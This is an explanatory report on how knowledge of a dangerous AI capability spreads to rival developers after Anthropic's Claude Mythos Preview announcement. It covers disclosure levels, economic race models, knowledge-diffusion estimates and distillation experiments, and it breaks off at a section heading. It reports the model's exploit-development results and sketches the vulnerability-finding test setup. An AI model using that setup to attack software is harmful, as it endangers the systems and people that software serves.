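# How know-how spreads after one AI developer demonstrates a dangerous capability

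## What a demonstration reveals and how rivals can learn from it

On 7 April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks against them. The company limited access to a group of firms and open-source bodies, for defensive work. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to actors less committed to safety.

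Other developers may reach a dangerous capability soon after the first developer does for two reasons. They may learn something from the leader, or they may have been about to reach it anyway, working with similar chips and the same published research. The two cases look similar from outside because both lead to several announcements in a short time.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it kept

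Anthropic published detailed evidence of what the model could do. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and described a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security. They also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. When both models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another trial, across roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third step of a five-step severity scale.

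The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded systems.

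Anthropic withheld the information someone else would have needed to build the model. It did not publish the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document issued on the same day, describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says that Anthropic filtered the data and removed duplicates, and explains which web pages the company's crawler does not visit. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers but declined to describe those advances, calling the details "research-sensitive". It also withheld nearly all the flaws it had found, because more than 99% of them had not yet been patched. For some of them it published cryptographic hashes, which would let it prove later what it had known.

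Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release others of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as a primary reason for the restriction. Google and some of the other partners train their own models, so a few competitors had lawful access from the start.

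### Thresholds, crossings and trigger events

Developers try to settle in advance what counts as dangerous. They publish safety frameworks that describe capability thresholds, usually in terms of what a model would enable people to do, with precautions for each. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing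 power grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in the doubled year.

A *threshold crossing* is a model reaching a level of dangerous capability that its developer or an outside evaluator had defined in advance. The *trigger event* is the moment when the crossing becomes publicly known. Mythos Preview fits the first definition a little awkwardly, because none of the four thresholds Anthropic checked it against in the system card covers cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern autonomous AI. Anthropic said its policy had not required the restricted release. But AISI had its own threshold in the 32-step attack, and an outside evaluator's threshold also counts.

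News that a developer has crossed a capability threshold may come months after the crossing, or before it. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the official announcement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic declared in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

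This affects how one measures the *lag*, the time between the first developer (the *leader*) reaching a level of capability and a later developer (a *follower*) reaching the same level. If the leader had the model well before announcing it, measuring from the announcement makes the follower look faster than it was.

### Levels of disclosure

A trigger event can give away very little or nearly everything. The table runs from least to most.

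| What others get | Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 | What a follower can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| News that it was done | Yes | Redirect its own research |
| How well it was done | Yes, in detail | Judge how much effort the goal deserves |
| Roughly how | A few hints | Narrow the search for a method |
| Access to outputs | Partners only | Train a model on them |
| The full method | No | Repeat the work |
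| The weights | No | Run or modify the model itself |

Real cases do not always move through these levels in order. A developer that sells access to a model reveals its outputs without explaining how it was built, and one that releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may still keep its training data secret. The level of disclosure also changes after the first day. Later in 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a successor, Claude Mythos 5, and sold the public a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Paying customers could now collect outputs from a model in this family, but *Behold Mythos!* noted that Anthropic had again kept the architecture and training methods secret.

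### Four routes to a follower

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A rival needs access to the stronger model's outputs but doesn't need to know how that model was built. *Reasoning traces*, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, are especially useful for this, but a developer can hide them while still selling the answers. Mythos Preview was initially limited to fifty-odd known organisations, which should have made it hard to collect outputs on a large scale unnoticed. That is a reason to expect that rivals gained little from distilling it in its first weeks.

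To copy a technique, a rival needs at least a rough account of the method, whether published or leaked. Even the hints of 7 April were of some use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a rival could infer that no special programme of attack training was needed. They also described their test in enough detail for others to imitate. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, had it rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain bugs, set separate copies to work on different files, and used a final copy to discard trivial reports. Anyone with a strong model could run a similar test and perhaps discover that the model was more capable than they had thought.

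Anthropic evidently thinks the finer details are worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A firm has commercial reasons to do this even if its rivals would gain little, so the redactions are weak evidence of how much rivals would gain. Secrecy also protects less if others can work out the missing piece for themselves. In one outside test that Anthropic describes in the system card, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the same insights as Mythos Preview.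 The test conditions were favourable to the models, because the task was narrow and every attempt got quick feedback.

Know-how can spread through staff moves without any public disclosure. Researchers who change employers take with them *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that written descriptions do not fully convey, such as a sense of which experiments are worth the computing time. Rivals learn from a demonstration whose staff have done something they have not, which gives them a reason to hire. For Mythos Preview, the people with this knowledge could be identified. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved to find out whether AI had contributed much to the advances behind the model.

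The *existence-proof effect* is the change in others' research caused by learning only that something can be done, so it requires only the lowest level of disclosure. A developer that had considered a line of research too uncertain can now assign people and chips to it with less fear of a dead end. How much this helps depends on how surprising the news was, and the evidence on that is mixed. A month before the 7 April announcement, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the new model a major advance in exploit development. AISI, however, described the model as part of a field in which cyber performance was already improving rapidly. A rival that had been following that trend learned less from the announcement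 than the headlines suggested.

### Acceleration, and two things that resemble it

The question is whether the trigger event causes *acceleration*: how much sooner a follower crosses because of the trigger event, compared with what would have happened without it. Let *L* be the date on which the leader crosses, *F* the date on which the follower does, and *F*₀ the date on which the follower would have crossed if the leader's result had stayed secret. Then

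lag = *F* − *L*

acceleration = *F*₀ − *F*

Nobody observes *F*₀, the date the follower would have crossed without the demonstration. Suppose the leader crosses in January and the follower in July, a lag of six months. If the follower would otherwise have needed until October, the acceleration is three months. If it was on course for July all along, the acceleration is zero. The lag is the same in both cases, so even an exact measurement of how quickly others matched Mythos Preview would not show how much the demonstration accelerated them.

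The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a developer which has not yet crossed the capability threshold will do so. If a trigger event raised a follower's hazard rate from a steady 5% a month to a steady 10%, its average wait would fall from 20 months to 10. But when several developers cross close together, this does not show that an event raised their rates, since the rates may already have been high.

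Developers may reach a dangerous capability at about the same time because of a *common cause*, something they all share, such as better chips or public research, without one developer's success causing another's. Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview offer evidence both for and against this explanation. If the model's cyber skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, then every developer making similar improvements was on course to develop the same skills. But Anthropic also measured its models' progress on a combined index of benchmarks and found that the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to particular human advances, which it would not describe. Rivals that lacked those advances would have had to invent them, find a substitute or get them from Anthropic.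 The error bars on the measurement are wide, and Anthropic did not know whether the steeper trend would last.

People also mistake a change in their own beliefs for acceleration. After learning that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, a sensible observer would raise the odds that some other company had a similar unannounced model, perhaps from 10% to 30%. That inference can be sound because developers share so many inputs, and it may bring the observer's forecast forward by months. But the rival is no further along than it was the day before, and its progress speeds up only if it does something differently.

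These effects matter for proposals to halt training once a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its current policy does not bind it unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic (2026) has made clear that it remains free to pause when it sees fit. The company argues that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument assumes only that the others continue as before. If a demonstration greatly accelerates followers, stopping the leader alone would leave them moving faster than they were before the announcement, and they would keep what they had already learned from it.

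## What models of research races predict

Economists have modelled races between research firms for decades, usually with patents in mind. Their models predict when a leader's success should speed a follower up, slow it down or change nothing. The effect depends largely on how hard the follower was already working and whether coming second is worth anything. The models can't show how much Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's rivals.

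### The hazard-rate model

In the simplest model, a firm working on a solvable problem has a constant hazard rate, and twice the effort gives twice the rate. If full effort gives a hazard rate of *h* per month and the firm puts in a share *e* of full effort, its chance of success within *t* months is 1 − exp(−*eht*). But firms often don't know whether their approach can work at all. An observer who thinks it feasible with probability *p* should therefore estimate

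chance of crossing within *t* months = *p* × (1 − exp(−*eht*))

A leader's success raises *p* for everyone who hears the news, and it may lead the follower to change *e*. Copying the leader's methods would also raise *h*, but the classic models leave copying out. The follower reaches the capability sooner only if *e* or *h* rises.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being feasible, and full effort on a feasible approach gives a hazard rate of 0.10 a month. A follower that devotes 30% of full effort to it then has a hazard rate of 0.03 a month. If the approach is feasible, the follower has a 30% chance of succeeding within 12 months. An observer who doesn't know whether it is feasible would put the chance at 15%.

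Then the leader crosses the threshold with the same approach and announces it. The observer raises its estimate of the follower's chance from 15% to 30%, although the follower has changed nothing. If the follower also doubles its effort, its chance rises to 51% and its average wait falls from 33 months to 17. Of the 36-point rise, 15 points come from the observer's inference and 21 from the follower's acceleration.

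This assumes that what worked for the leader will work for the follower. If the leader has far more chips, its success might raise the probability for a smaller company to only 80%, and the observer should stop at 24% instead of 30%.

A constant hazard rate also has the odd implication that a firm that has worked on a solvable problem for three years is no closer to solving it than one that started this morning. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops that assumption and lets firms accumulate knowledge. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind then works to catch up, unlike in earlier models. This model is closer to AI development, where a company keeps its code and data from one attempt to the next. Assuming a constant rate is a reasonable simplification for separating inference from acceleration, but it is a poor way to estimate how long a particular developer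 will take.

### Encouragement and discouragement

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's progress in a research race can be good news as well as bad. Until the 1990s, models of these races had treated it only as bad news. In Choi's model, the firms don't know the true hazard rate, so they don't know how hard the problem is. When one firm succeeds at an intermediate stage, the others are discouraged because they are further behind and less likely to win. But they are also encouraged, because they learn that the project may be easier than they feared. Choi sums this up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be stronger. Choi also offers the model as a possible explanation of why firms shelve innovations, presumably because a firm that expects its success to encourage rivals has a reason to keep that success quiet.

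Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, work out when the firm that is behind gives up. Two competitors have to complete stage A and then stage B. Stage A may be impossible, but if it can be done then so can B. The first to finish B takes the final prize. Suppose one competitor completes A and everyone hears about it. The other now knows that A is feasible, but it is a stage behind. It keeps working only if the final prize is worth at least

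(*c*/*μ*) × (1 + (2*μ* + *r*)/*λ*)

where *c* is the cost of a month's full effort, *λ* and *μ* are the hazard rates for stages A and B, and *r* is the discount rate. The leader needs only *c*/*μ* to keep going. If *λ* is 0.10 a month, *μ* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.01, the leader continues for any prize worth at least 20 months of full-effort spending, while the laggard needs 42 months' worth. With a prize worth 30, the laggard quits just after learning that the problem can be solved. With a prize worth 50, both carry on.

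This condition doesn't include the original doubt about feasibility, because the news has removed it. Before the news, that doubt determines whether firms think the work is worth doing. Bimpikis and colleagues conclude that discouragement outweighs encouragement when everyone already knew the goal was reachable, but that the reverse can hold when they did not.

In some models, discouragement is much stronger than this. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a race in which a follower drops out as soon as it falls slightly behind, even though it could still win. The follower may keep competing if the race has several stages and it can leapfrog the leader. It may also keep competing if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, though this effect disappears as the delay shrinks to zero. AI developers can leapfrog each other from one model to the next,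 and they keep models to themselves for weeks or months. Both facts suggest that followers in AI are less likely to give up than the firms in the most extreme patent models.

There is a simpler reason to expect this. A patent gives the first firm the whole prize, while an AI developer that reaches a capability second can still sell it. Before the leader crosses, a month of full effort gives the follower a chance *p* × *h* of coming first. After the leader crosses, it gives a chance *h* of coming second. The return on effort therefore rises if

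value of second place > *p* × value of first place

If *p* is 0.5, the news encourages the follower only if second place is worth more than half of first place. If *p* is 0.9, second place has to be worth more than 90% of first place. This rule of thumb ignores discounting and anything the follower might gain by waiting, but it suggests that the same second prize can encourage followers after a surprising result and discourage them after an expected one.

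Rivals that had followed the trend in cyber performance had some reason to expect Mythos Preview. If they did expect it, and if finishing second is worth nearly as much as finishing first, the announcement should have barely changed their effort.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

A follower might hold back on purpose so that someone else pays to find out whether the approach works, instead of working at its own pace until news of the demonstration arrives. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, showed that when firms can see the results of each other's experiments, information becomes a public good that each firm would like the others to provide.

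Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give a version with hazard rates. Each player divides its effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that is either good for everyone or worthless for everyone. A good one pays out at random times. While nothing happens, the players slowly lose confidence, and the shared belief *p* changes at the rate

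d*p*/d*t* = −*K* × *λ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *K* is the total effort that all players put into the risky activity and *λ* is its hazard rate per unit of effort. The first breakthrough lifts *p* to 1, and from then on everyone puts full effort into it. Keller and colleagues compare this to oil companies near an unexplored site. Each would like another to drill first, and once one of them strikes oil they all drill there.

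Free-riding considerably reduces how much the group learns. Suppose a good risky project pays on average twice as much as the safe one, the hazard rate is 0.10 a month and the discount rate is 1% a month. Five cooperating players would keep trying until their estimate of the chance that the project is good fell to about 2%. A single player would stop at about 8%. In the symmetric equilibrium, five self-interested players also stop at 8%, so the extra four add nothing to total experimentation.

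Bolton and Harris use "encouragement" to mean that a player may experiment more today to get others to experiment tomorrow, which is different from Choi's effect. Keller and colleagues find no encouragement in Bolton and Harris's sense in their own model, because a player whose experiment succeeds already knows everything the others could find out.

In this model, an announcement causes the largest possible acceleration, because some firms may go from no effort to full effort immediately. But the model assumes that one player's success doesn't harm or discourage the others, and that all players can see each other's failures. AI developers, by contrast, compete for customers and rarely publish failed training runs. A company also can't put off general work on coding and reasoning to wait for a rival's results, because it would lose its existing business. Waiting is more plausible for a costly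 side project, such as a large effort to train a model specifically for cyberattacks.

A leader's silence also affects a follower's belief that an approach works. In the earlier example, the leader works at full effort and the follower at 30%. If the leader would announce any success at once, the follower's belief should fall from 50% to 17% after a year without news. If the leader would keep a success secret, the follower can learn only from its own failures, and its belief should still be 41%. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) finds that firms that grow pessimistic this way cut their research spending and may leave the race. More competitors make each firm work harder for a given belief, but they also affect how fast beliefs change, so adding competitors doesn't always increase effort at a given date.

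Routine, prompt announcements can therefore slow followers down before anyone succeeds and speed them up afterwards. Bimpikis and colleagues compare a contest with a live leaderboard to one that announces only the final winner. They assume that both have the same expected budget and that the leaderboard contest's final prize is large enough to keep the laggard working. The contest without a leaderboard is then more likely to produce a finisher, but any finish comes sooner with a leaderboard.

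The effect of disclosure also depends on how the prize is divided. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) shows that if the winner takes everything, announcing each success immediately produces the most innovation, but that changing the disclosure rule and the division of the prize together can produce still more. The contest designers in all these models want somebody to succeed. For a dangerous capability, the aim may be that nobody does, and the policy that best encourages innovation could be the worst one to adopt.

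### When the acceleration vanishes

The same 12-month example, with different assumptions about the follower, gives very different answers. The columns for inference and acceleration are in percentage points.

| Follower | Chance before the news | After the news, original plan | After the news, actual response | Inference | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles effort from 30% to 60% | 15% | 30% | 51% | 15 | 21 |
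| Was already at full effort | 35% | 70% | 70% | 35 | 0 |
| Was 90% sure already, stays at 30% effort | 27% | 30% | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Doubles effort, but needs nine months to do it | 15% | 30% | 36% | 15 | 6 |
| Loses heart and halves effort to 15% | 15% | 30% | 16% | 15 | −14 |
| Would have quit after six months, doubles effort instead | 8% | 16% | 51% | 8 | 35 |
| Was waiting, goes from no effort to full effort | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0 | 70 |

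A follower already at full effort is the easiest to misread, because the leader's announcement contributes nothing to its progress but raises the observer's forecast by 35 points. If the follower then crosses within the year, the announcement will seem to have caused it. For a follower that loses heart, the forecast hardly moves, because the good news about feasibility almost exactly cancels the fall in effort. An observer who looked only at the forecast would miss a large slowdown.

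If a follower's managers were about to close its project before the demonstration, comparing its new effort with its old effort understates the acceleration, because the project would otherwise have ended. Outsiders seldom know about such plans, which is one reason why *F*₀, the date on which the follower would have crossed anyway, is hard to estimate.

Mythos Preview's rivals may have most resembled the follower that is already working at full effort. Every large developer was already working on the general coding and reasoning skills that Anthropic credited for the model's success, and news about cyberattacks would give them little reason to work harder on those skills. The announcement could still have led rivals to test their existing models for attack skills or add specialised training, and they may have been able to increase those efforts substantially. Evidence that a rival moved people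 or chips after 7 April would therefore be a better sign of acceleration than the date on which it matched Mythos Preview.

### Knowledge that leaks at a steady rate

The followers in these models learn that something can be done but never copy how. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds copying. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what an agreement between rival powers to pause frontier AI would need, which depends partly on how fast a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

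progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part, the diffusion term, closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. It covers any transfer of knowledge from the leader and does not distinguish between distillation, copied techniques and hired staff.

Gan sets *δ* at 10.6% a month. If the leader made no progress and the follower did no research of its own, half the gap would close in about six and a half months, and 28% would remain after a year. Copying alone would never close the gap completely, because the follower would have less left to copy as it caught up.

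In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has to make the last part of its progress mostly through its own slow research. Halving *δ* lengthens this to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3, so in this scenario a leader that wants time would gain more from halving leaks. Gan did not model what either would cost.

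Gan's model bears on the argument that if one developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. In the model, that pace would be slower than before, because a halted leader gives its followers less and less to learn from. If the leader instead keeps moving at a steady speed, faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles where the follower moves as fast as the leader. A leader that speeds up therefore eventually speeds up its follower by the same amount, and its lead widens.

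These results depend on the size of the diffusion term, which Gan did not measure. Gan chose *δ* so that the model would reproduce two estimates from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by a forecasting group. The group put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason was that Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms discovered in America, but it gave no data.

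Gan's inference runs as follows. A follower that keeps pace six months behind, entirely through its own research at a constant speed, would need six months to catch a halted leader. If it would really need 12, some of its present speed must come from the leader and would dry up. In a simplified version of the model, with *u* as the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts,

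catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

With a 12-month catch-up time, a lead of 4, 6 or 8 months implies that diffusion supplies 94%, 80% or 58% of the follower's progress. The share is just as sensitive to the catch-up time, which is also a guess. With a six-month lead, cutting the catch-up time from 12 months to nine lowers the share from 80% to 58%. Gan acknowledges that the diffusion parameters are "not identified causal estimates". They also can't serve as independent evidence that diffusion is strong, because the AI Futures Project had already assumed that it is.

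Gan's results suggest that the figure could be checked by estimating how much computing power followers use for research. If 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. With no diffusion, the follower would need half the leader's computing power to stay six months behind. Gan's intermediate cases imply that a follower with about 7% of the leader's computing power gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, and one with about 18% gets 41%, under the model's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A decent estimate of followers' research computing power would therefore narrow the range considerably, though the result would still depend on the square-root assumption and on followers using their chips as efficiently as the leader does.

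The model also has no trigger event. Diffusion depends on the size of the gap, whether or not outsiders know about it, so Mythos Preview would have begun helping rivals in February, when only Anthropic's staff could use it. Knowledge could spread that early with people or through theft, but not through distillation. A more realistic *δ* would start low and rise with each level of disclosure, but each level would need its own estimate.

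### Idea hazards and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can do harm, without using equations. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already public. Bostrom did not try to determine how common or serious these harms are.

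The formal models already include part of the idea hazard. In Bostrom's example, merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. This is the jump in *p* in the hazard-rate model, and Choi's version also includes the discouragement that Bostrom leaves out. A follower can also learn from an idea which approach to try, as happened with the idea of using fission for a bomb, and that would raise *h* too.

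Bostrom also anticipated the diffusion term, suggesting that know-how might leak faster as the technological gap grows. His version is more pessimistic than Gan's in that if a country can keep at most about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level secret, introducing new generations faster may not widen its lead at all, and will only push both countries towards more destructive weapons sooner.

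The race models leave out the attention hazard because their firms either choose between one risky project and a safe alternative or decide how hard to work on a single problem. A real developer, like the adversary Bostrom imagines, has a long list of things it could try and can't examine them all. An announcement can move one item to the top of the list without showing that it is feasible. Suppose everyone in the worked example had been certain from the start that the approach would work, but the follower gave it only 30% effort because other projects seemed more urgent. If the leader's success persuades the follower to double its effort, its chance of crossing within 12 months rises from 30% to 51%. The whole 21-point increase is acceleration, since the follower already knew the approach was feasible.

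A result that surprises no expert can still speed up followers if it changes their priorities. This weakens the argument that Mythos Preview had little effect because rivals could predict it. It also complicates secrecy. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. When Anthropic called the details of its research advances "research-sensitive", it withheld the methods but told its rivals that there was something worth looking for.

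## Experiments on training a model from a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the easiest to isolate of the routes that Gan's diffusion term combines, because researchers can train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs and compare the results. They call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. In experiments, a student can gain a large part of a teacher's skill at mathematics, sometimes within hours. It is less clear how much of this a rival could do with only a paid account, and the evidence on dangerous skills is indirect.

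### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A neural network that chooses among possible answers assigns each one a probability. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training a small network to reproduce all of a large network's probabilities, including those of the wrong answers. In the paper's example, a network that sorts photographs gives a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A small network that reproduces both probabilities learns something about how the large one generalises.

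Many of these probabilities are too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every score by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting it:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the score of answer *i* and *q*ᵢ its probability. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 4 they give 67%, 24% and 9%, so the unlikely answers now count for something. Training then minimises

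loss = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × *C*(teacher, student, both at *T*) + *w* × *C*(correct answer, student at 1)

Here *C* is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is lowest when the student's probabilities *q* equal the target probabilities *p*. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to give the right answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight *w* on the second term. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's gradient by a factor of *T*², and multiplying the term by *T*² cancels this effect.

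In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained without the large one's outputs made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, which closed 91% of the gap.

### Learning from text, and from graded attempts

A language model makes such a choice for every token it writes, so in principle a student could match the teacher's probabilities at each one. Today, developers usually use a cruder method, in which they send the teacher many questions, save the answers, and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token. The student learns which token the teacher wrote, but not how probable the other tokens were. If the saved text includes reasoning traces, the student also learns the steps that led to the answer.

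Fine-tuning has a well-known weakness. The student practises on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, and after an early slip it may be in a position that no example covered. In *on-policy distillation* the student attempts the question itself and the teacher grades the attempt. In the standard version each token gets the score

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

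and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3 and the student becomes less likely to write it again. Repeating this over many attempts reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student itself writes.

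| Method | What the follower needs from the teacher | Possible with paid access? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Its probabilities for each token | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The text of the traces | Only if the seller shows them |
| On-policy, scored by probability | Its probabilities for the student's own text | Rarely |
| On-policy, judged from text | Answers, and in some versions grades | Yes |

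*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their probabilities. With a teacher such as GPT-5 or Claude, a customer gets only text. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on that text as the standard approach. This is technically possible, but sellers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to train competing models this way. With an open-weight teacher, a follower can use every method in the table.

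### From copied style to copied skill

Early results with language models were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

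Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling one of the tests. Training on these raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 20 to 27, whereas training on broad conversation data had lowered it to 15. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 17 to 22. ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger model closed 64% of its gap with ChatGPT and the smaller one 36%. This fits their view that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model already knows.

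Less than two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had much more success with the same basic method. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it fine-tuned existing open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, its own reasoning model. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. After more than 10,000 training steps, this model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's samples solved 72.6%, and R1 itself solved 79.8%. On a coding test, the three models scored 40.2%, 57.2% and 65.9%, in that order.

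This comparison comes close to measuring acceleration, because it shows a follower with and without the leader's outputs. But the advantage is in percentage points, and converting it to months would require knowing how long the model without a teacher would have needed to reach 72.6%, if it could reach it at all. A better reinforcement learning recipe would also have narrowed the difference. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning traces because it owned the teacher, and a rival might not have them.

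The weakest models may gain the most from training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek reports that in early trials, reinforcement learning did not usefully improve the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one on AIME problems, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved 55.5% of them. A different small model, already specialised in mathematics, did improve without a stronger model's outputs, but solved only 22.3%.

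Three differences might explain the contrast with 2023. The later students started from better base models, their data concentrated on problems with definite answers, and it contained worked reasoning instead of chat. Because all three changed at once, the two papers can't show which mattered most.

### What makes good training data

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, separated some of these influences in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them. Average scores depended heavily on the choice of questions, ranging from 38.8 with the best source of coding questions to 21.6 with the worst. Using two good sources of questions gave better results than mixing sixteen. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was a useful way to enlarge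 the dataset. Removing answers that looked wrong did not significantly improve results.

Training on more examples also helped. The first OpenThoughts model learned from 17,000 examples and solved 14.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. Later models solved 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million, though the recipe and the teacher also changed. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites evidence that tens of thousands of traces are enough for a student to reach comparable reasoning ability. The OpenThoughts results suggest that this is optimistic for a small student.

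The number of answers a follower needs matters for detection, since a million are harder to collect unnoticed than 20,000. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that typical datasets have around a million prompts and that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part. A follower still has to do that work itself. Lambert is giving an insider's judgement and reports no new experiment.

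### Grading the student's own attempts

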